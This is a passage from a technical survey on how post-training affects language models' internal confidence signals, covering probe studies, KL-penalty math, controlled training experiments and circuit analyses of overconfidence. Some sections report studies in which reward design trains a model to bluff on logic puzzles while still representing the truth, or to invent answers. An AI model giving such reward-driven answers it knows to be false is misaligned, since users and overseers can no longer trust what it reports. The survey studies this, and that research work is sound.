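which is low when w points towards no token in particular. From the quarter of neurons with the longest vectors, they took the ten with the lowest variance. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence.

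That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The same neurons with the same weights could be less active after post-training, which would raise the model's confidence. The comparison still makes it unlikely that post-training works by creating new entropy neurons or removing old ones.

### Checkpoints from each stage of training

The developers of the OLMo models publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage of training, which lets other researchers see when a change occurs. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fitted probes on OLMo 3 to detect false statements. They built the statements in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The test statements concerned kinds of fact that were absent from the training set. The table gives the error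 of refit probes, defined as 1 − AUROC:

| Model | 1,000 labels, base → post-trained | 1 million labels, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.21 → 0.14–0.16 | 0.111 → 0.096 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.15 → 0.10–0.11 | 0.072 → 0.062 |

Post-training lowered the error at every number of labels. With a million labels, the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training were within 0.002 of each other, so nearly all of the gain came from SFT. Post-training lowered the 7B model's error much more with a thousand labels than with a million, which suggests that it mainly made the information easier to extract. Most of the signal came from pretraining, during which the 7B model's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model.

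Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern at all seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the instruct versions had 13% to 40% lower error than their base versions. Two newer post-trained models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 that Wu and Wei's trend predicts for a Qwen3.5 base model of that size. Wu and Wei did not compare these two models with their own base versions, so the small difference is only weak evidence that post-training increased the error.

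SFT also brought the largest change in Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting words and asked for one name's task. The base OLMo 2 7B model gave the wrong task in 194 of 400 trials, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The accuracy of a probe for the right task rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with SFT and then levelled off. The rank correlation between the probe's ranking of the possible tasks and the model's own also rose, from 0.37 before SFT to 0.67 after.

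Neither series shows any loss of the information tested. But the correct answers in both tests do not depend on the model's information about itself. The OLMo 2 test measures how well a model tracks information in its prompt, and that ability could improve even while the model's representation of its own reliability gets worse.

### When reinforcement learning moves the direction

Ravulapalli and Chadha then followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems. The accuracy of a probe fitted on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. About half of the first probe's drop therefore came from a mismatch between the old probe and the new hidden states. The other half may reflect lost information, or information that had become harder for a linear probe to read. Another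 held-out probe from the same training run showed no clear trend, which makes it less certain that information was lost. The data behind these figures is not yet public.

Other runs of reinforcement learning leave the hidden states almost unchanged. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a preliminary test of four models trained from their base versions by reinforcement learning alone. On a set of safety prompts, the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after training averaged at least 0.9998, and a transferred safety probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. In models trained to imitate another model's outputs (distillation), the average similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. The paper rightly draws no general conclusion about reinforcement learning from this test, because the four models changed too little to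 test whether a probe still works after a larger change.

A harder test is to train a model until its answers are systematically wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) did this in *Honesty Is a Race* with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a goal followed from given facts and rules. The model received a reward b for saying that the goal was derivable, even without a valid proof. It received a reward r for saying that the goal was not derivable and listing everything that was, if a checker accepted the list.

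Before reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 77% of the model's lists on the easier puzzles. If b and r are equal, an honest attempt at an underivable puzzle therefore earns on average only 0.77 times as much as the bluff, so training favours the bluff. In runs where honesty collapsed, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the underivable puzzles. A linear probe from before reinforcement learning could still read the truth in these collapsed models on the easier puzzles.

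This is a clear case of a model keeping information that it does not use in its answer, and it keeps the direction as well. The case is also artificial, because Bottman and Oblomkov designed the reward to favour one wrong verdict. They started from an instruct model they had fine-tuned on the puzzles, and the probe read whether a goal was derivable, not how sure the model was.

### Fine-tuning that removes "I don't know"

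Further SFT can make an assistant stop admitting ignorance. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA. Afterwards, the model was much more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions. The researchers then used probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, a dataset built around false premises. Probes refit on the fine-tuned model had high AUROCs at every layer, as did probes transferred from the model before fine-tuning.

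After only 60 training updates on examples of when to say "I don't know", the model recovered much of its earlier honesty. Shi and colleagues then restored selected weights, about 20% of the total, to their values before fine-tuning, with a small correction to keep them compatible with the rest. Over five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, this raised the average F1 score for identifying the unanswerable ones from 52% to 73%. Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.65% to 30.3%).

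The transferred probe is the best evidence here that the information survived fine-tuning. Restoring the old weights also worked, but that could have brought back information that fine-tuning had erased. The probe may be detecting only that a question sounds odd, as questions with false premises often do, and a model can represent that without representing the limits of its own knowledge. The "before" model was already an assistant, so the experiment shows the effect of extra fine-tuning, not of turning a base model into an assistant.

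### Uncertainty that resembles people's

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 base models with their instruct versions, using people's uncertainty as the reference. One of its datasets contains 421 four-option general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered. The paper measured human uncertainty on a question by the entropy of people's choices among the options.

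Instruction tuning weakened the correlation between human uncertainty and nearly every measure of the models' output uncertainty. It also worsened calibration on many multiple-choice measures, though some measures improved when the models answered freely.

The researchers then fitted a linear regression at each layer to predict human uncertainty from the hidden state. For Gemma 2 9B, the best layer's predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with human uncertainty, compared with 0.32 for the best output measure. This comparison favours the regression, because Moore and colleagues fitted it to human data and picked its best layer. The result shows that hidden states contain information about which questions divide people. A model could have learned this from a question's wording and topic, and it may easily answer a question that people find hard.

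### Mapping an assistant back to its base model

Most of these studies test whether a model represents statements as true, keeps track of its prompt, recognises odd questions or predicts human disagreement, rather than the calibration of its own answers. Teplica and colleagues measured calibration on the models' own answers with refit probes, but they trained those probes on correctness labels.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found a way to avoid the labels. They began by letting the assistant answer a question and giving the same question and answer to its base model. The confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the T tokens of the answer:

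c = (1/T) Σ_t p_base(y_t | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

This requires running a second model. To avoid that cost, Tan and colleagues learned a linear map from the assistant's final hidden state to the one that the base model computes for the same text:

h_base ≈ W h_post + v

They chose W and v to minimise the squared distance between the two sides. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped hidden state into token probabilities, and their average gives the confidence. The training needs questions and the assistant's answers to them, but no information about which answers are right. These are the ECEs on two sets of questions:

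| Assistant | TriviaQA: own token probability | TriviaQA: mapped | TriviaQA: base model | Natural Questions: own token probability | Natural Questions: mapped | Natural Questions: base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.338 | 0.316 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.271 | 0.230 |

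The map halved the average ECE across the study's five question sets. On TriviaQA it brought the assistants close to their base models, so the assistants' final hidden states must still contain most of the information needed to reproduce the base model's confidence. The map also recovers the base model's faults. On Natural Questions the base models were themselves badly calibrated, and the mapped confidence was slightly worse.

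Post-training seems to have distorted the scale of the assistants' own token probabilities more than it removed information from them. Tan and colleagues rescaled those probabilities with a temperature fitted on correctness labels, which gave Brier scores on TriviaQA of 0.170 for Llama, 0.185 for Qwen and 0.194 for OLMo. The base models' confidence scored 0.172, 0.179 and 0.195, so the assistants' rescaled probabilities were about as useful as those of their base models.

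A temperature fitted on one question set had an ECE that was 0.089 worse on average on other sets. The linear map did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar sets, partly because it did not learn the assistant's accuracy on its training questions, so a change in accuracy could not affect its calibration in the same way.

On TriviaQA, the ECE of OLMo 2's own token probabilities rose from 0.163 after SFT to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. The mapped confidence had an ECE of 0.058, 0.027 and 0.031 at the same stages. Later training therefore made the model's own probabilities less calibrated without making the base model's confidence harder to recover. The confidence that the model stated in words became better calibrated, with its ECE falling from 0.300 after SFT to 0.205 after RLVR.

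The map has about 16.8 million parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, many more than an ordinary probe, so it may rebuild part of the base model's confidence from general features of the question and answer instead of reading a confidence signal the assistant has kept. Tan and colleagues also did not test whether the assistant uses the recovered information when it states its confidence.

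## Theory and controlled training experiments

Comparisons of released models can show that a signal survived post-training, but they rarely show which part of the training changed it or what the model should have believed. Li and colleagues avoided both problems by training small models in artificial worlds. They could calculate the correct belief at every moment, and they chose which part of it the reward depended on.

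### A world with a known belief

In the main world, a hidden state changes over time and emits tokens that give imperfect clues to it. The state has two parts, a task value and a nuisance value. The task value has three possible settings, stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time, and emits the symbol for its current setting 85% of the time. The nuisance value changes independently and emits one of two other symbols. Each token combines one symbol from each part, which gives six possible tokens.

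Someone who sees only the tokens can never be certain of the state, but Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each possible state. If all three task values seem equally likely and the symbol for the first value appears, the probability of that value rises from 33% to 85%. The set of these probabilities is called the belief state.

Li and colleagues pretrained four-layer transformers on such tokens until their predictions were nearly Bayes-optimal, and linear probes could then read the belief state from the hidden states. In post-training, the model had to output a token whenever a query appeared, and it earned a reward of 1 if the token's task symbol matched the current task value. The nuisance symbol did not affect the reward, so each task value had two equally good answers, and the base model favored one based on its belief about the nuisance value. That belief represents anything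 a model learned in pretraining that does not affect the reward.

Part of the belief about the nuisance variable does not affect the next-token prediction. Two of the three nuisance values usually emit their own symbol, and the third emits either symbol half the time. A model that splits its belief equally between the first two values and a model certain of the third both assign each symbol a 50% probability. Their predictions differ only for later tokens. The paper calls this part of the belief invisible to the next token, and the rest visible.

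### Represented, used and how large

The experiments measured three things, each relative to the base model:

- Representation (R) is how well a linear probe, refit on the post-trained model, recovers the nuisance belief.
- Use (U) is how much the model's answer probabilities change when the researchers swap in a history with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols.
- Allocation (A) is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the nuisance belief accounts for.

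Information is erased if R falls. It is rerouted if R stays high and U falls, because the model still represents the information but no longer bases its answer on it. It is rescaled if R and U stay high and only A falls.

Allocation has to be measured separately because a network can shrink a signal without losing the information it carries. If one layer multiplies a signal by 0.1 and the next multiplies it by 10, the output stays the same. When Li and colleagues made this change in a trained network, the nuisance belief's share of the variance fell by a factor of 20 to 100, but R and U did not change.

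However, shrinkage can make a probe's results misleading. A probe needs large weights to read a small signal, but many correctness probes, including the Qwen probe of Xi and colleagues, penalise large weights. When Li and colleagues shrank the nuisance belief to 3% of its size, a probe without a penalty still explained 95% of the belief's variation, while a penalised probe explained only 14%. If a penalised probe does worse after post-training, the signal may therefore have shrunk rather than disappeared.

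### What the KL penalty preserves

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is called the reference. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If r(a) is the reward for answer a, training then maximises

Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β Σ_a π(a) log[π(a) / π_ref(a)],

where π is the model's probability for each answer, π_ref is the reference's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This means that r(a) − β log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] has the same value for every answer, which gives

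π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. DPO has the same ideal solution. Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z:

log[π*(A) / π*(B)] = log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / β.

Suppose the base model gives A 70% and B 30%, the reward for A is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The base log-odds are log(70/30) = 0.85. Training adds 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the new log-odds are 5.85 and the model gives A 99.7%. Someone who knows the rewards can subtract the 5 and recover the original 70%.

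The reward gap may also depend on how likely A is to be right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and the base probabilities are calibrated, the expected gap in this example is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The table gives the results of both kinds of reward with β at 0.1:

| Base probability of A | After training, fixed gap of 0.5 | After training, reward for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.55% | 91.7% |
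| 70% | 99.71% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 99.996% |

The probabilities in both columns are far too high, but they keep their order and each corresponds to a single base probability, so this is an extreme case of a distorted scale. A single temperature would not correct the fixed-gap column, because a temperature divides log-odds and this column needs a constant subtracted from them. The temperature that restores 70% in the middle row would give 74% in the last row, where the base probability is 90%.

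Answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the base model, for any β. If two wrong answers both earn zero and one was three times as likely as the other in the base model, it still is after training, although both are now much rarer.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. But this evidence is about what earns reward. The first example includes no new evidence about whether A is true, so 99.7% is a reasonable degree of belief only if the reward tracks truth that closely.

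The penalty also does not guarantee varied answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected reward, a goal the penalty counteracts but does not remove. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, even the ideal solution tends to concentrate its probability on a few answers when β is small or when correct answers earn equal rewards. This may help explain the response homogenization that Liu found.

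### What each kind of training did

The formula describes an ideal solution for the outputs, so it cannot say what training does to hidden states. These are the measurements in the main world, where 1 means no change from the base model:

| Training | R, visible part | R, invisible part | U | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.37–0.41 |
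| Reinforcement learning with β = 0.04, or DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| SFT | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| SFT, long training with strong weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.04, same decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

Training with the penalty rescaled the nuisance belief and kept the base model's odds between equally rewarded answers almost exactly, as the formula implies. When the penalty was removed, training rerouted the belief instead. The small transformers settled on one token for each task value and produced that token regardless of the nuisance history, although a probe could still recover that history.

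The choice of token was largely arbitrary. Li and colleagues repeated the unpenalised runs with eight random seeds for each of three pretrained models. All eight runs of a model nearly always settled on the same token, but the base model had preferred that token on average in only five of nine cases. After such training, a strong preference between two equally rewarded answers is weak evidence of what the base model believed.

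SFT rerouted the information more completely. The penalised model with β = 1 and one of the SFT models earned almost the same reward (0.691 and 0.693), but U was 1.00 in the first and 0.15 in the second. The difference arises because, when several answers are equally good, reinforcement learning with a penalty favours those the base model was already more likely to give, while SFT favours those in the training examples, which here did not depend on the nuisance history. Confident replies used as SFT examples similarly do not depend on what information the model has. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) also found that training a larger model on a few thousand labelled examples changed its answers but had little effect on what probes could read from the text.

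Only prolonged weight decay erased any of the information. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights that the training objective does not maintain shrink toward zero. Li and colleagues set it to 1 and trained for 50,000 steps, ten times as long as usual. Under SFT, R for the invisible part was 0.69 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 at the end, while the visible part mostly survived. With a KL penalty, even the invisible part kept an R of 0.64, so erasing the information required both strong weight decay and an objective that did not depend on it.

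Information that a network retains after training can still be hard to reuse. The researchers froze each network and trained a new linear output on a task that depended on the nuisance value. The output learned the task in 154 to 244 steps on the base models and in 233 to 432 steps after penalised training. After SFT, it failed to learn the task within 2,000 steps, although a probe could read the nuisance belief well. A developer trying to restore an assistant's calibration with a little extra training might have the same problem.

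### The same tests in language models

Li and colleagues then gave three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, long streams of tokens from artificial processes that were new to the models. Language models can infer the belief state of such a process from the stream alone. The probes recovered it about equally well before and after post-training, with R² changing by at most 0.05. The score for the invisible part changed by at most 0.06, apart from three larger changes in the smallest model. The hidden states in the later layers used 12% to 19% fewer effective dimensions after post-training, which a researcher looking only at dimensions might have mistaken for lost information.

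The researchers trained two of the base models on the main world with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. With the penalty weight β at 0.3 or more, the odds between equally rewarded answers returned to the base model's within 1,000 steps. With β at 0.04, the odds first overshot six- to ninefold, and in the one run that continued, they had returned by 10,000 steps. Without the penalty, the log-odds grew ten- to twentyfold. The nuisance belief stayed readable in every run.

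The language models therefore exaggerated the base model's response to the nuisance history, whereas the small transformers stopped responding to it. If log-odds grow tenfold, a 60% preference becomes 98%, and a single temperature of 10 would undo the change. Kadavath and colleagues corrected their RLHF model's calibration with a temperature of 2.5, which fits this kind of stretching better than the fixed shift in the worked example. Li and colleagues could not explain why the two kinds of model differ, so the small transformers are a poor guide to what happens without a penalty (β = 0), the setting in most current recipes for reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

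Feature comparisons in real models look less favourable to SFT. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) learned a shared dictionary of features from a model before and after training. After SFT, many features were almost unique to the new model and fewer were almost unique to the old one, while reinforcement learning produced few of either. The paper describes the features missing after SFT as erased, but a feature can also disappear from such a dictionary because the model now represents the same information along other directions or at a much smaller scale. The R test would need a probe refit for that particular information.

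### A direction that survived training to bluff

In the artificial worlds, reinforcement learning with β = 0.04 rotated the hidden-state representation of the nuisance belief by 20 to 77 degrees. Probes trained on the base model then failed, but probes refit after the reinforcement learning recovered almost all of the information. A transferred probe that still works is therefore strong evidence that the information survived training.

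Bottman and Oblomkov had such a success with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained to bluff on logic puzzles. They fitted a logistic probe at layer 27, on the last token of the prompt, to tell derivable goals from underivable ones. It was 99% accurate before reinforcement learning. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had almost entirely stopped calling underivable goals underivable:

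| Test on the ten collapsed models | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of refit probe | 97.5–98.8% |
| AUROC of transferred probe | 0.92–0.99 |
| Accuracy of transferred probe, original threshold | 51–73% |

The third row complicates the idea that these models represent the truth and merely answer otherwise. Training had moved the hidden states for underivable puzzles along the probe's direction until most crossed the threshold, so the old probe usually classified these puzzles as derivable, as the model did. They still scored well below the derivable puzzles, so the model had kept the distinction, even though its hidden states had moved towards the bluff along with its answers.

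This may be partly because the probe read the last token before the verdict, where a model may already be encoding its answer. The probe's direction could therefore mix the truth about the puzzle with that answer. Lu found a similar mixture in experiments with correctness and self-judgement. On harder puzzles, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, the transferred probe's AUROC in collapsed models was 0.90 to 0.95.

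Changing the payoffs changed the answers but did not remove the distinction. When an honest attempt initially earned more on average than the bluff, no run ended in collapse, and the transferred probe stayed accurate in the runs that ended honest. Rewards can also teach a model to understate what it knows. In a version with abstention, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved about 70% of school mathematics problems earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty was about 9, the model learned to say "I don't know" almost every time.

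### When entropy falls as well

The best counter-evidence comes from self-distillation, because a measure of uncertainty fell along with the use of words that express it. In this method, the same model acts as teacher and student. Only the teacher sees a correct solution, and training pushes the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared self-distillation with GRPO on mathematics problems.

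One study counted how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The model used them an average of 182.5 times per response when it worked alone but only 8.8 times when it could see the solution. In self-distillation, the model with the solution acts as the teacher, and the same model without it is trained as the student. The student copies the teacher's confident style without having the solution that justified it. After this training, the model's accuracy on one set of competition problems fell by about 40%.

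Kim and colleagues also measured token entropy, averaged over the response, as an indicator of internal uncertainty:

| Model | Before | After GRPO | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.378 | 0.401 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 0.100 | 0.291 | 0.099 |

They conclude that self-distillation genuinely reduces internal uncertainty. The DeepSeek result supports a reduction in entropy, but Qwen's entropy hardly changed.

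The missing words alone cannot account for the fall in DeepSeek's average entropy. Entropy at those words averaged 1.34, and they made up only about 1.4% of the tokens. Removing all of them would lower the average by roughly 0.014, but the measured fall was 0.130. Entropy must also have fallen at many other tokens.

Even so, token entropy is a property of the output, computed from the final probabilities. Averaging it over a long solution mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about wording, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore". Entropy can also fall when no information is lost. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.61 nats. If training triples the log-odds, the split becomes 93/7 and the entropy falls to 0.26, but dividing the log-odds by three restores the original split. GRPO raised entropy in both models even though it had no KL penalty, probably because the models learned to write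 longer and more tentative reasoning, so this increase is also hard to interpret as a change in the models' knowledge.

Kim and colleagues fitted no correctness probes, so their results cannot show whether self-distillation removed information about reliability. They do show that expression and knowledge are hard to separate in a reasoning model, since performance fell when the ten words were penalised during GRPO. Writing "wait" can lead a model to check a step it would not otherwise have checked, so changing how it expresses doubt can change the evidence it has when it answers.

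### From artificial worlds to preference tuning

The artificial worlds prove that post-training can change a model's decisions without erasing what it represents. Extending this result to confidence requires a further step, because the reward ignores the nuisance value, whereas a model's belief about which answer is right affects how much reward it can expect. A closer parallel to the nuisance value is the difference between being 60% and 90% sure of the same answer. A model that always gives its most likely answer gives the same one in both cases, so choosing an answer does not require it to retain that difference.

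Preference tuning also does more than ignore uncertainty. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour replies with high confidence scores, which amounts to a payment against expressing doubt. The KL formula suggests what this would do. Suppose a base model can state either "95%" or "70%", and states "95%" in 60% of its replies to easy questions and 20% of its replies to hard ones. If the reward model scores "95%" higher by 0.3 on every question, the results are:

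| Strength of penalty | Easy questions answered with "95%" | Hard questions answered with "95%" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| β = 0.04 | 99.96% | 99.78% |

With the weaker penalty, a user would see "95%" almost every time. The output probabilities behind that number would still differ between easy and hard questions, and a developer could recover that difference. This holds only if training reaches the ideal solution and the reward gap is the same for every question. A reward model that gives a larger bonus for confidence on obscure topics could reverse the order of the output probabilities, and a developer would then need to know the bonus for each question to undo the reversal.

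The artificial task also ended after a single decision, whereas an assistant writes hundreds of tokens and each one affects the next. The weight decay that erased information in the experiments was a hundred times the value Kim and colleagues used for GRPO, so weight decay seems unlikely to erase it in ordinary post-training. Li and colleagues did not measure rerouting or rescaling on natural tasks. Information that a model had moved into a nonlinear form would also appear lost to their linear probes.

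## Where in the network confidence departs from correctness

Suppose a model represents fairly well whether its answer is right but states 95% confidence regardless. Somewhere between its first layer and its output, the stated number must stop following that representation. Researchers look for the place with four main methods:

- They fit a separate probe at every layer and compare the results. This shows where a classifier can read the information, but not whether the model uses it.
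- They decode intermediate layers as if each were the last. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, normalises the hidden state h after a layer and multiplies it by the model's own output matrix W, so that scores = W · norm(h). The tuned lens adds a small correction that researchers fit for each layer.
- They estimate how much each component contributes to a chosen output, then replace the highest-ranked components' activity to check the estimate. This is circuit attribution, and the components and connections it picks out form a circuit.
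- They join the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, which is called model stitching. If the joined model behaves like the version that supplied its lower layers, those layers carry the difference between the two.

Layer-by-layer probes are better at showing where right and wrong answers can be told apart than where confidence is calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues probed all 36 layers of their forecaster and separated right from wrong forecasts best between layers 19 and 24. The probes' calibration, however, depended strongly on their design. Probes that weighted tokens by a trained attention step were persistently overconfident, while covariance probes ranked forecasts equally well and were far better calibrated. A well-calibrated probe at a given layer therefore does not necessarily show that the model is calibrated there.

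### Calibration from layer to layer

The logit lens avoids this problem because it involves no fitting. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) used it to compute accuracy and ECE after every layer on multiple-choice questions. In Phi-2, accuracy on humanities questions stayed near chance until layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. ECE rose from layer 25 to 28, then fell from layer 28 to 31. The answers were mostly settled by then, so the last layers were correcting the model's confidence more than its choices. The paper also found that shifting the hidden states slightly along a particular direction improved ECE without lowering accuracy.

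If post-training weakened this late correction, an assistant could become overconfident even though its middle layers had not changed. *Calibration Across Layers* does not test this, because it measures calibration layer by layer within individual models instead of comparing versions before and after post-training.

A model's output matrix is trained to decode only the last hidden state, so the lens may also make a middle layer look uncertain merely because its information is in another form. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* applied the tuned lens to five models and 12 datasets, and found that the probability of the final answer developed across the layers in much the same way for certain and uncertain outputs. Uncertainty that a probe can detect may therefore barely show in a decoded answer.

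### Averaging the last layers

Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, turned the lens into a confidence score called EAGLE. The model rates its own answer from 0 to 9. EAGLE decodes the last k layers at the token where the rating is due, averages each digit's score z over those layers, and takes the expected rating:

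C = Σ_s s · exp(z̄_s) / Σ_r exp(z̄_r),

where s and r run over the ten digits. The method needs no training, though the researchers tuned its settings on separate questions with known answers. These are the ECEs of the full method and of simpler versions:

| How the rating is read | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, most likely rating | 0.279 | 0.254 | 0.316 | 0.098 |
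| Last layer, expected rating | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.305 | 0.085 |
| Averaged layers, most likely rating | 0.283 | 0.254 | 0.318 | 0.101 |
| Averaged layers, expected rating | 0.017 | 0.076 | 0.221 | 0.030 |

Averaging layers hardly changed the result for the most likely rating, so the benefit of averaging probably came from spreading probability over more ratings. Suppose the last layer gives the rating 9 a score of 4 and the rating 5 a score of 0, which makes the expected rating 8.93. If an earlier layer gives both a score of 0, the averaged scores are 2 and 0, and the expected rating falls to 8.52. Dividing the last layer's scores by a temperature of 2 would give the same result.

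The AUROCs support this reading. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, EAGLE had an almost perfect ECE of 0.004 but an AUROC of only 0.55, so its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 7B on the same test, its AUROC was much better (0.74) despite a much worse ECE (0.168). EAGLE did improve discrimination in some cases, such as Qwen2.5 72B on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.70, against 0.55 for the best alternative tested. Choosing the highest-scoring of five answers also raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 71.3% to 74.8%, though Xiao, Dou and colleagues did not compare this with a majority vote.

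EAGLE varied which layers to average on GSM8K, and both ECE and AUROC were best for ranges that ended at the last layers. This result gives little support to the idea that the middle layers contain a calibrated confidence rating that the final layers replace. The middle layers may still contain the same information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

### The components that raise stated confidence

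Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the components that produce an inflated number. They had two instruct models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, answer a factual question and then state a confidence from 0 to 99. To follow confidence inside the network, they computed the target-set logit difference (TSLD), which compares the model's scores for the first tokens of high and low numbers:

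TSLD = mean score of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean score of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}.

The researchers then replaced the models' wrong answers in the prompt with the correct ones, changing nothing else. The resulting change in TSLD and the change in stated confidence correlated at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit only in the many cases where confidence fell sharply when the true answer replaced the wrong one. They scored each connection by multiplying how much the sending component's output differed between the two prompts by how sensitive TSLD was to the receiving component's input. They averaged that sensitivity over five points between the prompts, because a single measurement can miss a component that is already fully active.

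Keeping only the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, recovered at least 70% of the difference between the prompts. Keeping more raised the share until it levelled off above 85%. Removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of TSLD on the two question sets tested. In Qwen, the main components were the small neural networks in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model. In Llama, they were four of these networks between layers 14 and 27, and two attention heads (separate units of the attention operation) in layers 13 and 14. Most of the top components were the same across question sets.

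A control experiment shows what this circuit responds to. Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of text, illustrated here by a question about Henry Feilden's occupation to which the model had answered "architect":

| Replacement | Example | Average change in TSLD |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
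| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was true, false or absurd. The circuit evidently raises confidence in the model's own answer, largely regardless of whether that answer is right. This resembles Lu's finding that correctness probes tend to follow self-judgement.

But the search left out cases where the true answer raised confidence. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on those cases, none of the top ten components was among the original ten. The models may have another mechanism by which correctness affects stated confidence, in which case the published circuit is only part of the system.

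The researchers also searched for the components that retrieve the answer. In Qwen, only three of the top ten components for retrieval were also among the top ten for stated confidence, and the retrieval circuit ran through earlier layers. Teplica and colleagues had found that a probe's uncertainty estimate depends on the same computation as the answer. Zhao and colleagues combine the two results and suggest that the model computes its uncertainty during retrieval but produces its stated confidence elsewhere, with a bias towards high numbers. This would fit a model that keeps its uncertainty but does not use it. However, Zhao and colleagues did not trace an uncertainty signal through these particular models, and they tested no base models, so they can't tell whether post-training created the bias.

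### What the fall in ECE measures

Zhao and colleagues then altered the top ten components at the last token of the prompt in two ways. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with its average over prompts containing the true answer. Steering subtracted an overconfident direction scaled by a strength α. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, mean ablation cut Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018.

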